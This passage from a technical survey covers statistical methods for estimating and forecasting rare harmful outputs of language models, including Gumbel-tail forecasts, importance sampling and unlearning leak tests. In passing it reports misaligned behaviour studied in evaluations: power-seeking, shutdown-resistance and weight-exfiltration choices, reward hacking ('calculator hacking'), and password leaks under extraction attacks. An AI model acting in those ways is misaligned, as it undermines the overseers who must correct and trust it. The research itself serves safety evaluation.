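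Some of the variation between paraphrases may come from changes in meaning. In one original request, the user wants to dispute a credit card charge to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase drops the trick and asks for help to "proceed legally", which a model could reasonably treat as a milder request. Even so, a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from users who each phrase the request in their own way.

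What the estimates can do is describe a whole population of wordings. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose θ is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same population, the chance that at least one has a θ above τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

This is the earlier formula for at least one failure in n attempts, with prompts above τ in place of failures. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and predicted the worst θ in batches from the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds.

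This was a fairly easy test. A random split puts about seven or eight paraphrases of each request in the smaller set, so the test shows only that the method works on new wordings of requests already in that set. The values in the larger set also appear to be importance-sampling estimates; if so, the test would miss errors common to both sets. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt in the smaller set. If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds some threshold, a set of about 2,300 prompts will contain no such prompt 79% of the time, and the formula will then predict zero risk. Predicting beyond the worst prompt in the set requires extreme value theory, which the next section covers.

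### Rare outputs over random inputs

Earlier work sampled random prompts instead of sampling outputs to one prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small model that always picks its most likely next token would produce a particular rare token on random inputs. Two of its methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The paper tests all four only on tokens too rare for plain sampling to find with the same amount of compute.

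*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The input searches often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The better activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. The original scoring had also hidden the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

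Parulekar and Liu propose a method based on splitting, which turns one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of samples pass the first of six thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the final event has a probability of one in a million. As in Gneiting's forecasting example, the best method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on models with one and four layers and nearly tied for best on a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older activation method could do best because it tended to overestimate.

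### Markov chains over outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed, as Angell and colleagues do, but samples outputs with a Markov chain. At each step, the sampler cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. The chain converges to a distribution proportional to p(x)e^(bs(x)), where p is the model's original distribution, s is the score and b controls how strongly the chain favours high scores. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues run chains at several values of b, then reweight and combine the samples to recover the original distribution.

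Because the model generates each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The method therefore only requires a way to have the model continue a given text, not access to its weights.

They tested it on a model with eight million weights, trained on children's stories, using a standard index of reading difficulty as the score. The chains reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than 4.2 million plain outputs did, for about the same number of generated tokens. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude. Many of the "hardest" texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, because the index rates a very long nonsense word as difficult. A safety score could be just as easy to satisfy in a way nobody intended.

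The method also needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the event. A judge that answers only yes or no can't guide the chain until the chain finds a failure by chance.

### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested their method on events whose probability they could calculate accurately, such as a particular word fragment appearing somewhere in the output. Ordinary outputs almost never contain a rare fragment, but the model assigns it a probability at every step. Adding up those probabilities in each output until the fragment first appears, then averaging the totals over many outputs, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. About a million outputs gave reference values near 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of around 1%.

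As their proposal, they use a copy of the model retrained to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original. On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 outputs from the trained proposal typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of runs. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method, including training, used on average over 800 times less computing time than plain sampling.

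The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the best saving was a factor of 11. For the more common versions of that event, with probabilities above about 10⁻⁴, training the proposal took more compute than it saved. Harmful answers can take far more forms than three words in any order, so the factor of 800 is a poor guide to what a safety evaluator would save.

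They also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on the same kind of event, with a somewhat larger computing budget:

| Reference probability | Estimate by Yang and colleagues | Estimate by the method of Dorman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

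The Markov chains found none of the three rarest events, and Yang and colleagues warn that such chains can miss an event and still pass the standard convergence check. They didn't tune the chains for each event, though, and doing so might improve the results.

### Closed models, reasoning models and agents

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies cannot use most of these methods. Angell and colleagues need the model weights to build the proposal distribution and the target model's probability for every token to calculate an output's importance weight. Developers have both for their own models.

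Splitting can work without either. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. However, the randomness is again in the prompts, which are token strings that a formula generates from random numbers. The researchers describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

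Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but they tested neither. Length is a difficulty because the weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the e^D rule requires about two draws, even if every output counts as a failure. Over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a chain of reasoning, it requires about 5 × 10²¹.

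Returning control to the original model after a short opening avoids this, but only helps if the opening largely determines whether the output will be harmful. An agent might delete a database at its two-hundredth step for reasons unrelated to its first sentence. Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal towards a step the harm requires, such as issuing a delete command, even if many of the resulting runs are harmless. In their preliminary tests with word fragments, this kind of mismatch between the training target and the event was tolerable, but the error grew as the mismatch increased.

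## Forecasting the worst prompts at deployment scale

A safety evaluation usually covers hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model may receive billions. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak technique that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in deployment. Estimating θ more efficiently for each prompt doesn't solve this problem, because the riskiest prompts may not be in the evaluation.

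### When missing prompts carry the average

The gap can matter even if the decision depends only on the mean. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has θ = 0.5, and every other prompt has θ = 0.000001. The average failure rate is then about six in a million, and the rare prompts account for five of those six failures.

An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of the rare, risky ones. In that case, even if the evaluator measured every θ exactly, the estimated average would be one in a million, a sixth of the true value. The standard error would be zero because all 1,000 values would be identical. In the other 1% of evaluations, a single risky prompt would usually make the estimate more than 80 times too high.

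At a billion prompts a day, this model fails about 6,000 times daily, not 1,000. An evaluator would need to sample about a million prompts to expect ten of the rare kind. With fewer, the evaluator can only extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the evaluation, which requires assuming how the tail continues beyond them.

### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory studies the maximum of many random draws. Take the exponential distribution with mean 1, where a draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The chance that the largest of n independent draws is at most log n + x is

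$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n\;\to\;\exp(-e^{-x}).$$

The limit is the Gumbel distribution. Having more draws moves the maximum up by log n but doesn't change the shape of its distribution.

By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of the maximum of n draws, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape is one of three types. The Fréchet type comes from heavy tails that fall off like a power law, and the reverse-Weibull type comes mostly from distributions with a hard upper limit. The Gumbel type covers many distributions in between. The table gives the value that one draw in n exceeds.

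| Distribution | Type | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | Gumbel | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | Gumbel | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.26 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | Fréchet | 10 | 22 | 46 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Reverse Weibull | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

For the exponential distribution with rate 1, the value that one sample in n exceeds rises by 2.3 with every tenfold increase in n, so a straight line against log n gives perfect forecasts. The standard normal distribution is also of the Gumbel type, but its increases shrink as n grows. A line through its values at n = 1,000 and n = 10,000 forecasts 4.35 at n = 100,000, where the true value is 4.26. Extending a straight line therefore assumes both that the distribution is of the Gumbel type and that the value rises almost linearly with log n from the evaluation to the deployment.

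### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such a line to forecast the highest θ among n deployment prompts. They call it the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Estimate θ for each of M evaluation prompts.
2. Convert each θ to a score, ψ = −log(−log θ).
3. For each score, estimate the survival probability S, the share of all prompts that would score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(M + 1).
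4. Fit a line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
5. Set S = 1/n and solve for ψ.
6. Convert back with θ = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The double logarithm spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so the fitted line can never forecast a θ above 1. The score ψ is −3.0 for a θ of one in a billion, −1.5 for 1%, and 0.4 for 50%. The reason to expect a straight line in ψ is mostly an analogy with training. A language model's average loss, which is also a negative log probability, falls as a power law as training continues, and Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more prompts in search of a high θ resembles more training.

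Here is an invented example with 1,000 evaluation prompts. The ten highest values of θ, in units of 0.00001, are 120, 30, 20, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2. The riskiest prompt has θ = 0.0012, so its score is −log(6.73) = −1.91, and its estimated log survival probability is log(1/1001) = −6.91. The least-squares line through all ten points is

$$\log S=-4.97\,\psi-16.48.$$

For n = 100,000, log S is −11.51, which gives ψ = −1.00 and θ = exp(−2.72) = 6.6%.

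| Deployment prompts | Score ψ | Forecast of the highest θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.92 | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | 6.6% |
| 10 million | −0.07 | 34% |

No prompt in this evaluation fails more than about once in 800 tries, but a deployment of 10 million prompts is forecast to include one that fails about a third of the time.

### Three quantities from one line

Jones and colleagues call the highest θ among n prompts the worst-query risk. It matters if users can retry or share a prompt that works.

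The same line gives the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts with θ above a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to ψ = 0.37, where the line gives a share of about one prompt in 89 million.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one output. Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing a θ for each deployment prompt. They draw θ from the evaluation data if the prompt is ordinary, and from the fitted line if it is rarer than one in M. For fresh, independent prompts, this risk depends only on the mean of θ, as with the database-deleting agent earlier.

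If the 990 safer prompts in the example contribute almost nothing, the average failure probability in the evaluation is 2.1 in a million, which gives a 19% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 prompts. With the fitted tail, the average rises to 7.4 in a million and the chance to 52%. Most of that higher average comes from prompts with a failure probability above 1 in 1,000, which the evaluation barely covers.

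### Tests on up to 90,000 prompts

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a Claude model without safety training write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a particular fact. They then randomly split the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all from 2024.

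In most of these tests, θ was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the fact. Calculating it takes a single pass through the model. The comparison method, log-normal, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. Its last two rows come from a second set of tests, described below.

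| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest θ, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest θ, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 0.5, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

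The Gumbel-tail forecast was below the true maximum 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased. However, even a forecast set at the exact θ that one prompt in n exceeds would be too low in about 63% of deployments, because the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The Gumbel-tail rate is below both figures, so the method tends to forecast too much risk, at least on these prompts, which is the safer direction.

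The behaviour-frequency test used the probability of a key word in the fixed sentence. It included only evaluation sets in which no prompt exceeded the threshold, which is the case where a forecast is most useful. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4. Much of the error therefore came from chance differences in which prompts each set contained.

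The second set of tests concerned misaligned actions. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown, or moving the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The errors for the highest θ look tiny partly because many of these probabilities were already large and none can exceed 1. The advantage was much less impressive when no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed θ above 0.5, with errors of 0.19 and 0.28. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions.

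Forecasts can also help to choose between options. Jones and colleagues tested this in 223 simulated cases, where the choice was between spending a fixed budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or on fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

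### What ten points can miss

The forecast depends on only ten values, and the highest has the most influence on the slope. If the riskiest prompt in the worked example had θ = 0.0005 instead of 0.0012, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 6.6% to 3.2%.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why such forecasts tend to be too high when the tail is straight. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt. That prompt's true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,800 on a log scale, so the line reaches high scores too soon. Other rules for estimating S can remove this bias, but not the random scatter.

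Their more serious objection is that the evaluation may be missing some kinds of prompt. Suppose that, in the worked example, one deployment prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that gives θ = 0.9. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the trick. If it does, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be about 6.6%, although about ten of those prompts would have θ = 0.9. Fitting a better curve to the ten points would not help, because they contain no information about the trick.

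Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts too. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion weights. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 (Gemma 3 1B) to 246 (Gemma 3 27B). The error showed no consistent trend with model size.

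These forecasts used only 44 evaluation prompts, so the ten highest scores were almost a quarter of the sample and hardly a tail. The factors are also the worst over several deployment sizes, so they don't show how far off a forecast from 1,000 prompts would be. But they do show that the tendency to overestimate in the Claude tests is not a safety margin for other prompts.

Using more prompts doesn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. For a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum increased the evaluation from 1,000 to 5,000 to 25,000 prompts, always forecasting for ten times as many. The average error went from −2.5 to 0.4 to 3.4, where one unit is the rise in score when prompts become e (about 2.7) times rarer. The forecast went from too low to too high, perhaps because the scores level off near an upper limit.

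Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to fine-tune the model so that its riskiest prompts fall close to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the WildChat prompts, their first attempts made the models' replies unusable, but a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about three. Fine-tuning could be worthwhile for a developer who needs repeated forecasts for the same model, but it doesn't help an outside evaluator.

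### One sentence as a stand-in for harm

Scoring a fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model can reveal the same fact in many other words. An accurate forecast of the sentence's probability may therefore be far below the probability of harmful output in general, and the two probabilities may grow at different rates as prompts get rarer.

Schwarzer and Niekum told a four-billion-parameter model to keep a password secret, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with the password. The model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, but the score doesn't cover the 170 leaks in which the password appeared only later in the reply.

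Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They usually drew 100 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, forecasts of the highest θ were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest θ from the evaluation. The forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest θ was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above it in deployment.

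This is encouraging, though a key word can also appear in a warning or a refusal. Sampling noise is also a problem, because the ten highest estimates are high partly by chance. If 1,000 prompts all had θ = 0.5% and each got 100 outputs, the ten highest estimates would typically be 3% or 4%, and the fitted line would predict even riskier prompts that don't exist. The test could not reveal this error, because the deployment values came from the same kind of sampling. An evaluator can avoid it by drawing fresh outputs for the top prompts before fitting the line. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used can also estimate θ for any output that a judge would flag, with less compute.

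### When deployment brings different prompts

Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, so they tested a change in the number of prompts but not in the kind of prompts. A tail probability depends on both the model and the prompt population. For instance, Eshra and colleagues got substantially different probabilities for the same model when they changed the formula that generates their prompts.

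Overall similarity between the evaluation and deployment populations does little to ensure an accurate forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be as close as you like in W₁, the sand-moving distance described earlier, while the scores of their one-in-n prompts differ by any amount. Moving two prompts in every n far up the scale is enough to create such a difference. In the password experiment, the squared forecast error became 4.5 times as large when the evaluation used the mildest kind of attack and deployment used the others.

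A developer who can put an upper bound on the shift can adjust the forecast for it. If prompts above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation population, the developer can forecast as if the deployment had ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 prompts from 6.6% to 18%. No such bound exists for a kind of attack that is absent from the evaluation population.

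OpenAI has tried to avoid the mismatch by replaying real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and used the rate of each type of misbehaviour as a forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over several GPT-5-series releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

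The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the training objective). This error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the change in prompts from one release to the next had only a modest effect on average rates. The simulation did better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue in only 11 of 20 categories. However, it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

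These are average rates, and a modest shift in an average can hide a large shift in the worst prompts. The study's threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic. A behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations, so replaying traffic misses some rare failures that only extrapolation or a targeted search can reveal.

Adaptive users are harder to account for than a fixed shift. Under the worked forecast, 100,000 independent prompts with one output each would produce 0.74 failures on average. If one user finds the prompt with θ = 6.6% and 10,000 others copy it, they will get about 660 failures. Jones and colleagues did not test adaptive users, but they suggest continuing to forecast after release and using the highest θ in recent traffic as a warning signal. The developer can then refit the line as new kinds of prompt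 arrive, and estimate how many more prompts the model can receive before one is likely to have a θ above a chosen threshold.

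## Summarising graded severity and testing claims about tails

So far, every output has counted as either a failure or not. A judge can instead score how severe each output is, say from 0 for harmless to 10 for catastrophic. The evaluator then has a distribution of scores to summarise. Two models can have the same average score even though one occasionally produces a far worse output.

### Two models with the same average severity

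Suppose models F and G answer the same request. Each model's output gets one of the ten scores below, all equally likely.

| Model | Severity scores |
|---|---|
| F | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| G | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 |

A quantile shows where the tail begins. With ten scores, the 80th percentile is the eighth-lowest, which is 4 for both models. It doesn't show how bad the scores beyond it are. The tail average does, because it is the mean of the worst stated share of scores. If Q(t) is the quantile for a share t, the tail average of the worst share p is

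$$\frac1p\int_{1-p}^{1}Q(t)\,dt.$$

For the worst fifth of ten scores, this is the mean of the two highest.

| Statistic | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |
| 80th percentile | 4 | 4 |
| 90th percentile | 4 | 8 |
| Tail average, worst half | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Tail average, worst fifth | 4 | 8.5 |

A model dominates another at first order if it is at or below it at every quantile, the case in which the choice of statistic doesn't matter. Neither F nor G does this, because G has the lower median and F the lower 90th percentile. Second-order stochastic dominance is a weaker condition. Model F dominates model G at second order if its tail average is no higher for any share p, from the single worst output to the whole distribution. Adding up the worst scores one at a time is enough to check this:

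| Number of worst scores added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Model G | 9 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Model F's total is never higher, so model F dominates. Anyone averse to risk should then prefer it, as Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024). For severity scores, being averse to risk means treating each extra point as at least as harmful as the one before. If harm is the square of the score, for example, the average harm is 9.6 for model F and 18 for model G. A company that must apologise for every output scoring 3 or more has a different kind of loss and should prefer model G, which produces such outputs 40% of the time, compared with 70% for model F.

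A small change can break dominance. If one of G's two 1s were a 0, G's mean would be 2.9 and neither model would dominate, although G's worst outputs would be just as bad. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how large the violation is. They square the gap between the two curves of running totals, sum the squares over the stretch where the condition fails, and divide by the same sum over the whole range. The result here is 0.04%, so model F still almost dominates.

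### How much of the curve a sample determines

In practice, the evaluator has only a sample of scores. Let C(x) be the true share of outputs that score x or less, and Cₙ(x) the share in a sample of n. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves, whatever the distribution:

$$\Pr\left(\sup_x|C_n(x)-C(x)|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 outputs, ε is 0.043, so at 95% confidence the evaluator knows the whole curve to within about 4.3 percentage points.

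The band is useful at the median, which it places between the sample's 45.7th and 54.3rd percentiles, but it is useless at the 99.9th percentile, where it sets no upper limit on the true value except the top of the scale. The sample's 99.9th percentile could be the true 95.6th percentile. Narrowing the band to 0.05 percentage points on either side would take about 7.4 million outputs.

An evaluator who needs only one threshold, and chooses it in advance, can get a much narrower range from a binomial interval. If one of 1,000 sampled outputs scores above 8, the exact 95% interval for that share is about 0.003% to 0.56%, while the band gives 0% to 4.4%. The band is wider because it covers every threshold at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

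The difference matters most when a test finds no leaks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a one-sided band to bound the chance that a model reveals more than a given share of a secret. With 1,024 outputs, this bound can't go below 3.8% at 95% confidence, even if no output reveals anything. For the same result, the binomial bound for a threshold fixed in advance would be 0.3%.

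The band also gives an interval for the mean if the scores are bounded. On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean is the area above the curve between 0 and 10, so an error of at most 0.043 in the curve's height changes the mean by at most 0.43. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the same error could change the mean by 43.

### Why an average needs an upper limit on the scores

Now suppose the score is the money an agent loses on a task, with no upper limit. One agent loses $1 on every task. Another loses $1 billion on one task in 100,000 and $1 on the rest, so its mean loss is about $10,001. As with the rare, risky prompts in the previous section, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably include none of the tasks with $1 billion losses, and the two agents' results will then be identical.

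To be right 95% of the time for the second agent, a method for computing intervals must give one that includes $10,001 even when every observed loss is $1. The same argument works for any larger disaster, such as one that costs $1 trillion and makes the mean $10 million, so the interval can't have a finite upper end.

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that this problem has no general solution. If a method gives valid 95% intervals for the mean of every distribution with a finite mean, its intervals will include any given value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true mean is, so they are uninformative about the mean. More data doesn't help, because for any sample size a disaster can be rare enough that the sample will probably miss it and severe enough to change the mean substantially.

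The median doesn't have this problem. It is $1 for both agents, and with 1,000 observations the interval from the 469th-lowest to the 532nd-lowest value contains the true median at least 95% of the time for any distribution. An evaluator may still need the mean, for example to set aside money for losses, but must then justify a limit on the size of a loss. If no task can lose more than $1 million and all 1,000 tests lose $1, then at 95% confidence the probability of a disaster is at most about 0.3%, and the mean loss is below about $3,000.

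Unseen outcomes can change a tail average more than the mean. Suppose 1,000 outputs all score 0 on a scale that stops at 10. If outputs with a severity of 10 had a probability of 0.3% but did not appear in the sample, they would raise the true mean by only 0.03 but the average of the worst 5% by 0.6. The theorem does not apply to failure rates, because each output counts as 0 or 1. It also does not apply to scores on a scale that stops at 10, but only because a $1 million loss and a $1 billion loss can both score 10.

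### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Graded scores are common in tests of unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular information, such as private details or a copyrighted book. Auditors have usually checked one greedy answer per question. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. Because these are upper bounds, the share of questions whose true chance is above 10% may be smaller.

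They also tested a small model on a benchmark of invented authors, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the true one. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different distributions of scores across 1,024 sampled answers. For two methods, the average sampled score across the benchmark matched the greedy score, at about a third of the maximum, so only the spread of sampled scores showed that some answers leaked much more than others.

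Scholten and colleagues suggest summarising such results by the mean plus twice the standard deviation. This is easy to compute but can rank models in the wrong order. A model that always scores 0.5 has a summary value of 0.5. A model that scores 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half has a summary value of 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, although it never does worse than the first. Nitsure and colleagues list the standard deviation as a risk measure that can conflict with second-order dominance, while tail averages can't.

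Someone trying to extract a secret can ask repeatedly, so Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, use the expected score of the worst of k answers. If the score is yes or no, this is ASR@k applied to forgotten facts. To estimate it from n sampled answers, they in effect average the highest score over every possible group of k. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as s₍₁₎ to s₍ₙ₎, this is

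$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}s_{(j)}\binom{j-1}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which the j-th score is the highest. If the ten scores for models F and G were samples, the estimate for one try would be 3 for both models, but the estimate for the worst of five tries would be 3.9 for F and 7.5 for G.

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that was supposed to forget 20 of 200 fictional authors. They used a second model to judge whether each answer implied the correct answer.

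| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO, a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

NPO has a leak rate of 74.5%, but a model that never saw the authors reaches 62.2%, presumably because 128 tries allow many lucky guesses. Only the excess over that baseline, about 12 points, is evidence that NPO remembers information. BLUR-NPO's average of 55.2% is below the baseline, so it is not evidence that BLUR-NPO remembers anything, although it could still leak on particular questions.

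An example from a news benchmark shows how a model can guess a correct answer. The question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model trained without the news article also gave 669 in one of its 64 answers.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the fourth row as a remedy. It makes a model's answers about forgotten topics less varied, so sampled answers rarely differ from the greedy one. It greatly reduced leakage in their tests, but here the model with the penalty leaked slightly more than plain NPO.

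Sampling settings can also hide a leak. These results use top-p = 1, which allows any token. With top-p = 0.2, the model chooses only from the most likely tokens that together make up 20% of the probability. Under that setting, leakage barely rose with more tries, even at a temperature of 1. A low score can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model. On a biology test with four-option questions, the NPO model scored 26% regardless of the number of tries. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

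### Do tail averages change rankings?

Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 models on 5,000 instruction-following examples, combining eight automatic scores into one. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that measures how often a model beats others, but near the bottom by every other ordering they tried.

Models F and G show how this can happen. If we pair every score from F with every score from G, G has the less severe output in 57 of 100 pairs and F in 30, yet F dominates at second order. The two measures can disagree because win rates don't measure how badly a model loses. But one of the orderings that put Flan-T5 near the bottom was based on ordinary quantiles, so the Flan-T5 result is stronger evidence against counting wins than for using tail averages.

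In the toxicity test, tail averages made no difference to the overall ranking. Five models each produced about 200,000 completions, and the first-order and second-order rankings were identical on the combined set of prompts. Changing the text that the classifier scored had a larger effect, moving Falcon 40B from fourth when it scored only the completion to second when it scored the prompt as well.

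The abstract of *SHARP* claims that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. The study tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with three language models as judges. Its detailed results don't support the claim, because in every pair of models whose tail averages differ more than twofold, the means differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

| Model | Mean risk | Tail average, worst 5% |
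|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

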